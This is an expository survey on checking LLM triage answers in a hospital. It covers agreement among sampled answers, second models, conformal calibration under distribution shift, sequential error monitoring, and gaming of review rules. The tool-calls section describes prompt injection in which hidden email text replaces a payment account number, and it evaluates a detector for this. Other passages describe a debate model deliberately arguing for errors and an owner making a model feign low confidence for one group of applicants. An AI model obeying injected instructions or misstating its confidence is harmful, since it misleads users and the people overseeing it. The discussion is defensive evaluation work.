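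Some methods train a model without known answers by rewarding whichever answer wins the vote among its own samples. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), this training makes the model collapse onto its initial majority answer. If the model's sampled answers about a patient split 70/30 before training, they would eventually become unanimous, whether or not the majority was right.

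### Asking a different model

The most direct way to catch errors that a model repeats across samples is to ask a second model with different weaknesses. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. If a hospital used two models with this little overlap and accepted an answer only when all samples from both agreed, a floor of 24 percent would fall to about 2.3 percent.

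*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports the best results for this approach. Four models from different developers each answered every question once. On competition mathematics, all four agreed on 85 percent of problems, and their shared answer was right 99.5 percent of the time. On GPQA, unanimous answers were right only 76.9 percent of the time.

How much a second model helps depends on its accuracy and on how far its errors coincide with the first model's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, combine the two in one formula. If the models are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

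$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

When there are only two possible labels, two models that are both wrong about a patient must agree. Suppose each model is wrong for 20 percent of patients. If their errors were independent, they would agree on the wrong label for 4 percent of patients. Liu measured an average error correlation of 0.47 between models from different families and 0.68 between repeated runs of one model. With these correlations, the share would rise to 11.5 and 14.9 percent, respectively, so disagreement would expose less than half of the first model's errors in either case.

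Choosing a more accurate second model can reduce shared errors more than choosing one from a different family. In tests on 15 open models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that reduces shared errors from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but the second model is wrong for only 10 percent of patients, shared errors fall to 6.3 percent.

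In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found far more overlap than Tan and colleagues did. They studied Jev, a model that grades texts by assigning probabilities to a fixed list of answers, and compared 84 of its most confident errors with the verdicts of three language models. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0 percent matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. For a second model of the same type, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent.

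The 9.6 percent figure counts a repeat only if the second model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, and it comes from open questions with many possible wrong answers. The 96.0 percent figure counts single verdicts on a model's most confident errors, on rating scales with a few levels. Triage also has few labels and depends on conventions about urgency, so the 96.0 percent figure is probably the better guide for a hospital.

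Models that get a multiple-choice question wrong often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 percent of the time, at least about double the chance rate. This agreement was higher among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

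Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts $k$ correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.391 on one language task and were worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time.

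Even in a very large pool of models, some questions get no correct answer. In Chen (2026), *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, all 67 models were wrong on 5.2 percent of competition mathematics problems and on 12.7 percent of GPQA questions without answer options. Voting cannot produce a correct answer to these questions, but if the models give different wrong answers, their disagreement can still trigger human review.

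### Changing the method or challenging the answer

A single model can also solve a problem in two ways. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, alternated between reasoning in words and writing a program that computes the answer, and stopped when the two agreed. The first two samples were enough for 78.6 percent of tasks. On held-out problems, an answer on which both methods agreed was "safe" at least 99 percent of the time, meaning that it was right or that the full set of samples would also have been wrong. This figure counts self-consistent errors as safe, so we can't tell from it how many of them the method catches. A hospital could have the model extract symptoms from the note and let a program apply a written triage protocol, but a misreading of the note could still affect both methods.

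Another option is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from a model's internal activity. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's activity. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe of Llama3.1-70B scored 0.87 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.83 for a probe of Qwen. A hospital that uses a closed model could therefore check its answers by probing an open model.

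Probes need labelled training cases and may not work on new kinds of question. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets and 0.64 to 0.66 on unfamiliar ones.

When a model's answers are unanimous, Wang, Wang and Yang's system searches medical texts for evidence supporting the other options, then asks the model to answer eight more times with those texts in view. The majority answer changed for 14.0 to 26.5 percent of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3 to 5.5 percent of right ones. MedQA had 100 wrong and 646 right unanimous answers. At these rates, escalating every changed answer would catch 14 to 27 of the errors and send 21 to 36 right answers to a doctor. This is better than choosing cases at random, but it would miss most of the errors.

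### Auditing unanimous answers at random

A hospital can also send a random sample of unanimous answers to a doctor. If the doctor checks 100 and finds four wrong, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that no more than 8.9 percent of its unanimous answers are wrong. If the doctor finds no errors, 59 checks are enough to set that limit at 5 percent, and 299 are enough for 1 percent. These limits are exact binomial bounds, the same kind Chen uses to estimate how often all models fail together.

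Auditing one unanimous answer in ten removes at most a tenth of the self-consistent errors, so the audit's main use is to show whether the hospital should trust unanimity. It also supplies labelled unanimous cases, which doctors would never see if they reviewed only split votes.

The doctor should assess the patient before seeing the model's label. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. If doctors tend to agree with the model, an audit would underestimate its errors.

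### When the question is ambiguous

Samples can also disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer. Suppose the nurse's note reads "chest pain since this morning" but doesn't mention whether the pain has stopped. The model may answer "urgent" when it assumes the pain continues and "can wait" when it assumes the pain has passed. Asking the patient would resolve the disagreement, while drawing more samples would only measure it more precisely.

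The hospital can test whether ambiguity in the note caused the split by adding the missing fact and sampling again. If the model always answers "urgent" when told that the pain continues and "can wait" when told that it has stopped, the ambiguity caused the whole split. If the votes stay at 70/30 in both versions, the split has some other cause.

The pattern of disagreement may also hint at its cause. Wang, Wang and Yang study a system that retrieves evidence and votes again when its samples disagree. They treat a minority answer that survives every round as a sign of real ambiguity, and minority answers that come and go as sampling noise. However, their measures of how the votes develop closely track the question's difficulty, so these measures may not distinguish an ambiguous question from a hard one.

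Ambiguity can produce agreement too, if the model always chooses the same interpretation. Liu traced some unanimous errors to a shared convention, such as giving a quantity in the default textbook unit. In the study by Rao and Callison-Burch, human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 confident Jev errors that had several ratings. Some of the models' shared "errors" may therefore be defensible judgements that differ from the raters' average.

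The hospital can separate the two problems by having several doctors label the same cases independently. If the doctors agree and the model's votes are split, the model is unreliable on that case. If the doctors are also split, the note or the definition of "urgent" needs revision. A single doctor's review would settle such a case without showing that the label was right.

### What each approach can do about both problems

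A vote test certifies only which answer the model gives most often, so it cannot detect an error that the model repeats across samples. The test can also hide ambiguity. If the model answers "urgent" for a patient 70% of the time, the test will certify "urgent" given enough samples, even if the 70/30 split comes from a missing fact. A small sample budget helps because it leaves more of these cases undecided, and a doctor can then ask the patient.

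The cost threshold accounts for self-consistent errors if the hospital estimates the chance of being right from graded cases, including unanimous ones. With the earlier threshold of 0.92, every MedQA answer would go to a doctor, because even the unanimous ones are right only 86.6 percent of the time. Challenging them with opposing evidence would not change that, because even at the most favourable rates above, 10.5 percent of the surviving answers would be wrong, and the threshold allows 8 percent.

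This approach can treat asking the patient a question as another action with its own penalty, so it is the best suited to cases where information is missing. It works less well when doctors disagree about the label, because the reviewer's accuracy is then not clearly defined.

Conformal calibration can screen out some wrong answers on which the samples agree, if the score uses more than the votes. Wang, Wang and Yang calibrated a score for unanimous answers that combined how the model responded to opposing evidence with how well the eight explanations supported one another. With a 10 percent limit on selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) and extra calibration data, the system accepted 21.9 percent of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 6.5 percent of those were wrong. With a 15 percent limit it accepted 89.2 percent, but accepting all of them would also have met that limit,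 with an error rate of 13.4 percent.

Any ambiguity in the labels also carries over to the calibration. If one doctor labelled each past case, the guarantee limits disagreement with that doctor's judgement. When a prediction set contains both labels, the reviewer cannot tell from it whether the note lacks a fact or the model lacks knowledge.

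## What happens to each method when the cases change

Estimates of how often an agreed answer is right come from past cases, but a hospital's cases change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a disease becomes more common in flu season and its symptoms can change when the virus mutates. A provider may also replace the model, or a hospital may adopt a system that another hospital set up.

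A mode certificate stays valid when the cases change because it uses only samples from the current question. It would fail only if the answer distribution changed while the hospital was still sampling. But even a valid certificate is less useful if the mode is right less often than before. Bayesian stopping rules are less robust than mode certificates if their prior comes from earlier questions.

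Suppose two hospitals run the lead-of-four rule on the same model. At both, the rule reaches a decision for 900 of every 1,000 patients, and the votes are lopsided enough that the accepted answer is practically always the mode. The mode is right in 95 percent of accepted cases at the first hospital and 80 percent at the second. As before, a wrong label costs 1,000 and a review costs 80, which includes the cost of the doctor's own errors.

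| Per 1,000 patients | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 180 |
| Average cost of accepting an answer | 50 | 200 |
| Average cost of a review | 80 | 80 |

The vote test works equally well at both hospitals, but the votes do not show that the second has four times as many errors. The cost threshold fails at the second hospital because its probabilities are no longer calibrated. If that hospital uses the first hospital's estimate of 95 percent, it accepts answers at an average cost of 200 when a review would cost 80. A conformal threshold set to limit accepted errors to 5 percent of all patients works at the first hospital, where the rate is 4.5 percent. At the second hospital the rate is 18 percent, because the calibration cases and the new cases are no longer exchangeable.

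### How far the error rate can rise

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses this distance to limit the damage when exchangeability fails. Each past case $i$ gets a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the new case gets a weight of 1. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the result, the chance of an error is at most

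$$\alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z, Z^i), \qquad \tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

Here $Z$ is the sequence of past cases followed by the new one, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence with case $i$ and the new case swapped. If the cases are exchangeable, the swap doesn't change the distribution of the sequence, so the bound is $\alpha$ again.

In the two-hospital example, each case ends as accepted and right, accepted and wrong, or undecided. Swapping a case from the first hospital with one from the second gives a distance of 0.149. If all 199 calibration cases come from the first hospital, the bound is 19.8 percent, close to the true rate of 18 percent.

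*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* suggests giving recent cases more weight, which tightens the bound when older cases are outdated. Suppose 150 of the 199 cases come from the first hospital and 49 from the second. With equal weights, the bound exceeds the limit by 11.1 percentage points. If the first hospital's older cases count a tenth as much, the excess falls to 3.4 points, but the set then carries only about as much information as 81 equally weighted cases.

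The hospital needs labelled cases from the new population to calculate the distance. Without them, it can use the bound to see how the risk grows with the size of the change, but not to calculate how large the risk is.

### Reweighting old cases or refusing to certify

Under covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the chance that an answer is correct stays the same for each kind of case. The hospital can then correct its old data without new labels. Suppose 90 of the 900 accepted patients at the first hospital had vague complaints such as dizziness, and the model was wrong about 32 percent of them and 2 percent of the other 810. If the second hospital accepts 540 patients with vague complaints and 360 others, each old case with a vague complaint should count six times and each other case 0.44 times. The reweighted data give an error rate of 20 percent, which matches the true rate at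 the second hospital.

Suppose instead that the second hospital has the same mix of patients but defines "urgent" differently. Every weight is then 1, so the reweighted data still give 5 percent. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, note that reweighting works only if the relation between case and correct answer stays the same and the weights are known or very accurately estimated.

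A system can refuse to give a guarantee when the data cannot support one. The system in *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) either certifies that the error rate among accepted answers is below one limit and the accepted share of cases is above another, or refuses. It uses labelled old cases to assess the error rate and unlabelled new cases to assess the accepted share.

The researchers tested the method in 1,024 simulated settings. It issued certificates in 583 settings when the weights were known exactly, but in only eight when they were estimated. They found no violations in either group. Weighted conformal prediction, which does not guarantee both limits together, clearly violated them in 40 settings, and a rule that used estimates without a safety margin did so in 662. On real data, the method issued no certificate when the questions changed from Wikipedia passages to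 news articles. A later check suggested that no threshold could have met both requirements. Without a certificate, a hospital's doctors would have to review every patient until the hospital had labelled cases of its own.

### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal inference needs no model of the change. Gibbs and Candès adjust the limit after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

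The target $\alpha$ stays fixed, and $\alpha_t$ is the working limit for patient $t$. The value of $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the hospital accepted a wrong answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 5 percent and the step size $\gamma = 0.005$ that Gibbs and Candès used, accepting a wrong answer lowers the working limit by 0.475 percentage points. Any other case raises it by 0.025 points, so it takes 19 such cases to offset one error. If the limit falls below zero, the hospital escalates everyone until the limit recovers.

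Summing these changes gives a guarantee for any sequence of cases. After $T$ patients, the share of accepted errors exceeds the target by at most

$$\frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{T\gamma},$$

which is $11/T$ with these settings. The share is therefore at most 6.1 percent after 1,000 patients but could be 16 percent after 100. A larger step size shortens this period, but the threshold then swings more between too strict and too loose.

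Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on forecasts of stock-market volatility, aiming for ranges that contained the true value 90 percent of the time. A fixed level fell far short of that target for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method stayed close to it on all 12 stocks they examined.

In markets, the true value is known the next day, but a hospital may never learn the correct answer. For an escalated patient, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 0 whatever the correct answer is, so the update needs labels only for patients whose answers are accepted, and no doctor reviews those answers. If the hospital counts every unreviewed answer as right, the working limit rises from 5 to 30 percent over 1,000 patients. The hospital could update the limit only on a random tenth of its patients and check the accepted answers among them, but the method would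 then take about ten times as long to adapt.

Kotte compared fixed and adaptive thresholds on language-model tasks. Kotte first calibrated on the first 60 percent of each dataset and tested on the rest, which in one dataset meant calibrating on older news articles and testing on newer ones. The fixed threshold missed its target in 15 of 25 configurations and the adaptive one in 1. A second test involved moving between datasets, for instance from finding names in news to finding them in social media posts. With a 10 percent limit on selective risk, each method missed the target in 14 of 16 runs, and the adaptive method did so at each of seven step sizes. In the two runs where each method met the target, it accepted almost no answers.

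The adaptive results are hard to interpret because the printed update has the opposite sign from Gibbs and Candès's, so after an error it lowers the score an answer needs for acceptance. The transfer results suggest that the experiments used the update as printed. In eight of the 16 runs, the system escalated at most a tenth of the cases even though 43 to 73 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. A rule that became stricter after errors would have escalated many more. The comparison is therefore better evidence that fixed thresholds fail than that adaptive thresholds succeed over time or fail on transfer.

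Even a correct update would have had difficulty meeting the risk limit in the second test. The models' error rates on the new datasets were 40 to 84 percent, so any method had to abstain on at least a third of the cases. The update also controls accepted errors as a share of all cases, whereas the test limited selective risk, which is errors as a share of accepted cases.

Kotte also tested a monitor that is given the correct answer for every case, including those it does not accept. It can check how each threshold would have performed before it accepts anything, and it did not violate the limit in any of the 16 runs. On other data, where the limit was achievable, it accepted 65 to 97 percent of cases. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee staying within the limit under arbitrary changes if it gets labels only for the answers it accepts, because the first answer it accepts may be wrong.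 A hospital could get full labels by having doctors triage every patient for a trial period while the model runs in the background.

### What drift-aware weighting adds

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) combines reweighting with online updates. It predicts an upper limit for the risk score of each response, and a violation occurs when the actual score is higher. It gives past prompts more weight if they resemble the current one, falls back on recent prompts if few do, and updates the limit as Gibbs and Candès do. The table gives the share of violations in the 150 steps after a change, with a target of 10 percent. The real prompts came from a collection that tests for toxic text, and GPT-2, a model from 2019, wrote the continuations.

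| Method | Simulated data | Real prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 80.2% | 14.4% |
| Recent cases only, no online update | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without its online update | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| Recent cases only, with online update | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |

The online update accounts for most of the improvement. The long-run guarantee holds for any weights, so the weights can only affect behavior over shorter periods and how strict the thresholds are. At equal strictness, PromptShift-CRC differed from a plain adaptive method by at most about half a percentage point after a change. DtACI, which runs several step sizes at once and shifts weight towards those that work best, matched or beat it in most settings.

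Opoku and Banahene think similarity adds little because prompts on the same topic can carry very different risks. The main advantage of PromptShift-CRC was avoiding the worst choice of how many recent cases to use, and the best choice varied between datasets.

They also tested whether unfamiliar prompts could be used to trigger an alarm. On the toxicity data, the 10% of prompts least like earlier ones had a lower violation rate than the rest (4.4 percentage points lower with GPT-2). A hospital that watches only for unusual patient notes could therefore raise alarms at the wrong times.

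### Watching the error rate of a running system

Besides testing the votes on one question, the hospital can use sequential testing to check whether the system's error rate has risen across patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the original data and, after each new label, an anytime-valid lower bound on the current rate. They raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a set limit. The method ignores harmless changes, such as a new mix of patients whom the model handles equally well.

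Wald's test does not apply directly, because it requires the exact distribution of the data before and after the change. A betting test does not. Suppose the hospital audits randomly chosen accepted answers and wants an alarm if more than 8 percent of accepted answers are wrong. A bettor who expects the rate to rise to 20 percent multiplies the stake by $0.20/0.08 = 2.5$ after a wrong answer and by $0.80/0.92 \approx 0.87$ after a right one. As in the vote tests, raising the alarm when the stake reaches 20 units limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent.

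If the error rate among accepted answers is 20 percent from the start, the alarm sounds after a little under 50 audits on average. A hospital that audits one accepted answer in ten would have accepted nearly 500 answers by then, almost 100 of them wrong. Auditing a larger share would reduce both numbers proportionally.

A late change takes longer to detect because the bettor loses about 8 percent of the stake per audit while the error rate is 5 percent. After 100 such audits, it takes about 120 more to win the money back. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test crosses its threshold. This makes false alarms inevitable in the long run, so the hospital controls how often they occur. With a threshold of 1,000 units, false alarms come at least 1,000 audits apart on average, and the rise to 20 percent takes about 100 audits to detect.

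*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) runs a separate betting test for each candidate threshold. A hospital could use this to see whether a stricter threshold still meets its limit after the current one has failed.

Some methods need fewer true labels because a model supplies the rest. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rate from model-made labels and uses a few true labels to correct the bias. In its language-model test, each step had one question with a true label and 15 without. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error since the start passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when only the true labels were used. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, it came at about step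 450.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a method that needs no true labels in production. Zhang and colleagues object that the guarantees of label-free methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check. In their image test, another label-free method never raised an alarm, even though the error rate exceeded the tolerated level. A hospital that inferred errors from disagreement alone would likewise miss errors that the model repeats consistently across its sampled answers.

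### Why labels from escalated cases mislead

Zhang and colleagues assume that the labelled cases are random draws from the current stream. The labels that are easiest for a hospital to get come from escalated patients, who are not a random sample. In the two-hospital example, suppose the model's leading answer is wrong for 40 of the 100 escalated patients at each hospital. The same figures can describe one hospital before and after a change.

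| Error rate of the model's leading answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True rate among all patients | 8.5% | 22% |
| Estimate from escalated patients only | 40% | 40% |
| Estimate from escalated patients and a random tenth of the others, pooled | 23% | 31% |
| Same labels, with each audited patient counted ten times | 8.5% | 22% |

Errors among accepted answers quadruple, but the estimate from escalated patients does not change, so a test based on their labels would not detect the increase. Conversely, if the escalated patients' cases become harder while the accepted answers stay as accurate as before, the test can raise an alarm even though unreviewed answers pose no extra risk to patients.

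Pooling the two kinds of labels makes the change look much smaller than it is, because escalated patients are a tenth of all patients but more than half of the labelled ones. Counting each audited patient ten times corrects for this on average. With 90 audits and a true error rate of 20 percent among accepted answers, the estimate of that rate would typically be off by about four percentage points. If the hospital wants to monitor only false acceptance, it can use the audits alone.

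After an alarm, the hospital can temporarily send every patient to a doctor. This stops false acceptances and produces labels that do not depend on the votes, so the hospital can use them to recalibrate. Chen and Li suggest that a few hundred labelled cases are enough to move their system to a new subject without retraining the model. They trained a model on mathematics, then recalibrated its threshold for programming problems. At the longer of two length limits, recalibration reduced wrong submissions from 11.8 to 4.8 percent of all problems.

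## People who shape inputs or samples to influence the review decision

Unlike a flu season, people may change a hospital's cases in response to its review rule. A patient who could wait may want the hospital to accept a wrong "urgent" without review. Others may want to fill the review queue, such as a reviewer who is paid per case or someone trying to take up the doctors' time. A person who dislikes a decision may resubmit the case until they get a better one. The company that runs the model controls the samples, so it can make the model look less certain than it is or bill for unnecessary samples.

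### Steering the model's certainty

Sampling again does not protect against an altered note, because the model reads the same note each time. Suppose a patient whose chest pain has stopped says that it continues. The model may then answer "urgent" in all ten runs, and a vote test will correctly certify that "urgent" is the model's favoured answer, even though the description is false. Altered inputs can also scatter the votes and force a review. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, showed that someone who can alter a model's inputs can steer both its predictions and its uncertainty towards a chosen target.

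Disagreement can still help identify wrong answers when an attacker manipulates only some of the voters. Tang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Variance*, had five language models debate each question for five rounds and then vote. They made one model deliberately argue for plausible errors. On grade-school mathematics, wrong group answers still came with more uncertainty than right ones. The average difference was 2.2 to 3.5 standard deviations, depending on whether the measure tracked models changing their minds, models disagreeing with each other or the spread of the final answers.

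The attack still cut accuracy from 68.4 percent with no malicious participant to 54.9 percent with one, 41.8 percent with two and 9.4 percent with three. But it was meant to spread errors, not to make the group look certain, and the other four models had read the original question. If a hospital draws ten samples from one altered note, none of them is based on the original text, so the result is more relevant to a panel in which one model is compromised.

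### What protection cost in a test on tool calls

Conformal calibration can limit how often manipulated inputs get through, but it may interfere with many legitimate ones. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied language models that act through tool calls, structured commands such as "send this amount to this account". Hidden text in an email might replace the account number. The system scores each field of the command by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. If the score is too high, it restores a trusted value or blocks the field.

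Rahman and colleagues set a separate threshold for each role a field can play, such as the target of a payment, a password or the body of a message. A single limit for all fields can hide failures in the dangerous ones. Target fields made up about 12 percent of the total, so a 1 percent limit on violations across all fields would allow violations in about 8 percent of target fields. The method divides its error allowance equally among the roles so that all the limits hold at the same time with a chosen confidence. Roles with too few labelled examples have to share a threshold.

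The researchers replayed recorded runs of six older models, including runs with new kinds of attack.

| | No defence | One fixed threshold | Calibrated threshold for each role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Harmless fields altered or blocked | 0% | 6.6% | 30.6% |
| Tasks completed when the system restores flagged fields | 35.1% | 32.3% | 25.2% |
| Tasks completed when it rejects flagged commands | 35.1% | 27.2% | 9.9% |

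With thresholds left unchanged, the role-based method kept violations within a 2 percent limit in all eight tests with new attacks or models, while the fixed threshold did so in 61 percent of them on average. These measured results are not guaranteed, because new attacks break exchangeability. Recalibrating on labelled examples of the new attacks restores the guarantee but cannot make a weak detector useful. When attackers no longer left their exact text where the detector could match it, recalibration kept violations to 0.04 percent, but only by altering or blocking 84 percent of harmless fields.

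In triage, the hospital often has no trusted version of the patient's account to restore. It could still separate facts that staff measured, such as blood pressure, from facts that the patient reported, and calibrate a stricter threshold for answers that depend on the patient's report.

### Resubmitting until the answer is accepted

Suppose the hospital has a 5 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer each time someone submits a particular case, and each attempt draws fresh samples. Over $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

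$$1-(1-0.05)^n.$$

This is 40 percent after 10 attempts, 64 percent after 20 and 90 percent after 45.

A 5 percent rate averaged over all patients grows more slowly with repeated submissions. Suppose the system always accepts a wrong answer for 2 percent of patients, does so on one attempt in ten for another 30 percent, and never does so for the rest. The average is again 5 percent. If everyone submitted 20 times, it would rise to 28 percent, still more than five times the hospital's intended limit, because repetition adds errors only in the 30 percent group.

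One defence against resubmission is to pool all the samples for a case in a single anytime-valid test, whose error bound holds however often the votes are checked. Suppose a bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes half of current wealth on "urgent" before each vote, and the hospital certifies "urgent" once that wealth reaches 20 units. If the model is evenly split on a patient and the first ten votes are 5–5, the bettor has 0.24 units left. If the hospital starts a new test when the patient resubmits, eight "urgent" votes in a row will reach the threshold. If it carries the 0.24 units forward, the patient needs eleven in a row. Pooling keeps the chance of ever certifying this patient as "urgent" within 5 percent, however often the patient resubmits.

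Pooling does not protect the lead-of-four rule, which has no such bound when the model is evenly split.

The other defence is to divide the error allowance among attempts. With at most 20 attempts, each gets 0.25 percent, and the total chance of a false acceptance stays within 5 percent even if the attempts are not independent. The betting threshold rises from 20 to 400 units, so an honest patient who submits once needs fifteen unanimous votes instead of eight. If the hospital doesn't want to set a maximum, it can give attempt $k$ the share

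$$\frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}.$$

The first attempt then needs 10 unanimous votes, the second 12, and the twentieth 23. Pooling is usually better for a vote test because it keeps the evidence from earlier attempts. Dividing the allowance also works with a conformal threshold if the note stays the same, but a limit of 0.25 percent requires at least 399 labelled cases before the hospital can accept any answer.

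### When changed wording defeats pooling

Both defences fail if the hospital does not recognise a resubmission. A system that matches cases by their text would treat a reworded note as a new case and start again with one unit. Linking the test to the patient and the visit prevents this.

Even then, the patient can succeed by rewording. The 5 percent bound still holds when the wording changes, as long as "urgent" is not the model's favoured answer under any version, because every bet on it remains fair or unfavourable. But if the patient finds a wording that makes the model answer "urgent" 70 percent of the time, the test will certify "urgent". The earlier 5–5 votes only delay this, to about 60 new samples instead of about 40. Dividing the allowance does not help either, because it limits errors due to chance, and the new wording has changed the model's answer.

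Some changes to a note are legitimate, such as adding a new blood test result, and should start a new sequential test. The hospital could require staff to confirm the new fact first. It could also keep any case already sent to a doctor with that doctor, whatever the patient submits later.

Bank lending provides evidence that people do resubmit with changed inputs. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied 242,011 loan applications at a European bank. A computer scored each application and rejected it if the score missed a cut-off. Loan officers could not overrule the score, but they could change the inputs and try again, and they made 442,255 attempts in all. Their bonuses depended on the loans they made, not on whether customers repaid them.

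Officers made more attempts when the first score fell just short of the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off in January 2009, the jump in attempts moved to the new cut-off. In one case an officer lowered an applicant's recorded debts from €23,000 to €10,000, which helped the loan pass. The officer then corrected the figure to €19,000, saw the application fail and changed it back to €10,000.

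Some extra attempts must have been honest corrections, but an increase of one standard deviation in the number of attempts was associated with a 10 to 15 percent higher default rate, after adjusting for the loan, the customer and the officer. Attempts made in quick succession were also associated with more defaults. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), the later version of the study, describes the manipulation as widespread.

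Pooling would not have stopped these officers, because they changed the facts rather than relying on random variation in the score. A record of their attempts might have stopped them. The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt, and the full history was in a risk database that the bank rarely used. A hospital should keep every version of a note, and could send a case to a doctor after the third version, for example.

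### Filling the review queue

Flooding the review queue with cases that don't need review harms other patients. Suppose doctors can review 20 cases in a shift. Three clinics each send five cases that need review, and a fourth sends 60 that don't. If the doctors choose at random, each of the 15 cases that need review has a 27 percent chance of getting one. If the hospital limits each clinic to five places in the queue, the doctors can review all 15. This limit fails if one sender can pose as many clinics.

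Because the cost threshold falls as the queue grows, a hospital can also set a minimum for it. If many cases arrive at once, some patients will then wait longer, but the hospital will not approve doubtful answers just to clear the queue.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems that route each case to a model or to one of several experts. They showed that slightly altered inputs can send cases to a less suitable expert or overload a particular one. One possible motive is money, since a specialist paid per case gains from extra referrals and could share the proceeds with whoever arranged them. The paper's defence trains the router on both the original input and the most damaging small change to it. This made routing more robust on their benchmarks, but it covers only changes up to a set size, and a small change is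 hard to define for text such as a nurse's note.

Rewards can flood a review queue even if nobody intends to block it. The founder of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, describes an example in *The pressure* and earlier posts on the same blog. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15 percent of reports had been correct, but that share fell below 5 percent in 2025 as poor AI-written reports poured in. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026, and the number of reports dropped substantially. It had also moved to a different reporting platform, so ending the payments may not explain the whole drop.

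A new flood of reports began around March 2026, but these were detailed and mostly much better. They arrived more than once a day, about twice the 2025 rate, and took up almost all of the founder's working time. Removing a reward can therefore discourage bad submissions, but good ones can overwhelm reviewers too.

The project bans abusive reporters and favours minimum account ages, reputation scores and limits on how often people can submit. It decided against an entry fee, partly because a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. That objection is stronger in a hospital, where a fee could keep sick people away.

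### Owners who feign uncertainty

The organisation that owns the model may want some cases to go to review. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of applicants. Rejecting them openly could attract regulators, so the lender makes its model report low confidence for that group and sends the applicants through a slow and demanding review, which may lead many of them to give up.

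An accuracy check would not reveal that someone had lowered a model's confidence for certain people, because the model's answers stay the same. In one test on loan data, researchers did this for people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan, a group that made up about 2 percent of cases. Overall accuracy was 91.7 percent before the change and 91.8 percent after.

The manipulation does show up in calibration, because the model is right far more often than its stated confidence implies. Confidential Guardian sorts a set of reference cases into bins by confidence. For each bin $B$, it checks that

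$$\left|\,\text{accuracy}(B)-\text{average confidence}(B)\,\right| \le t,$$

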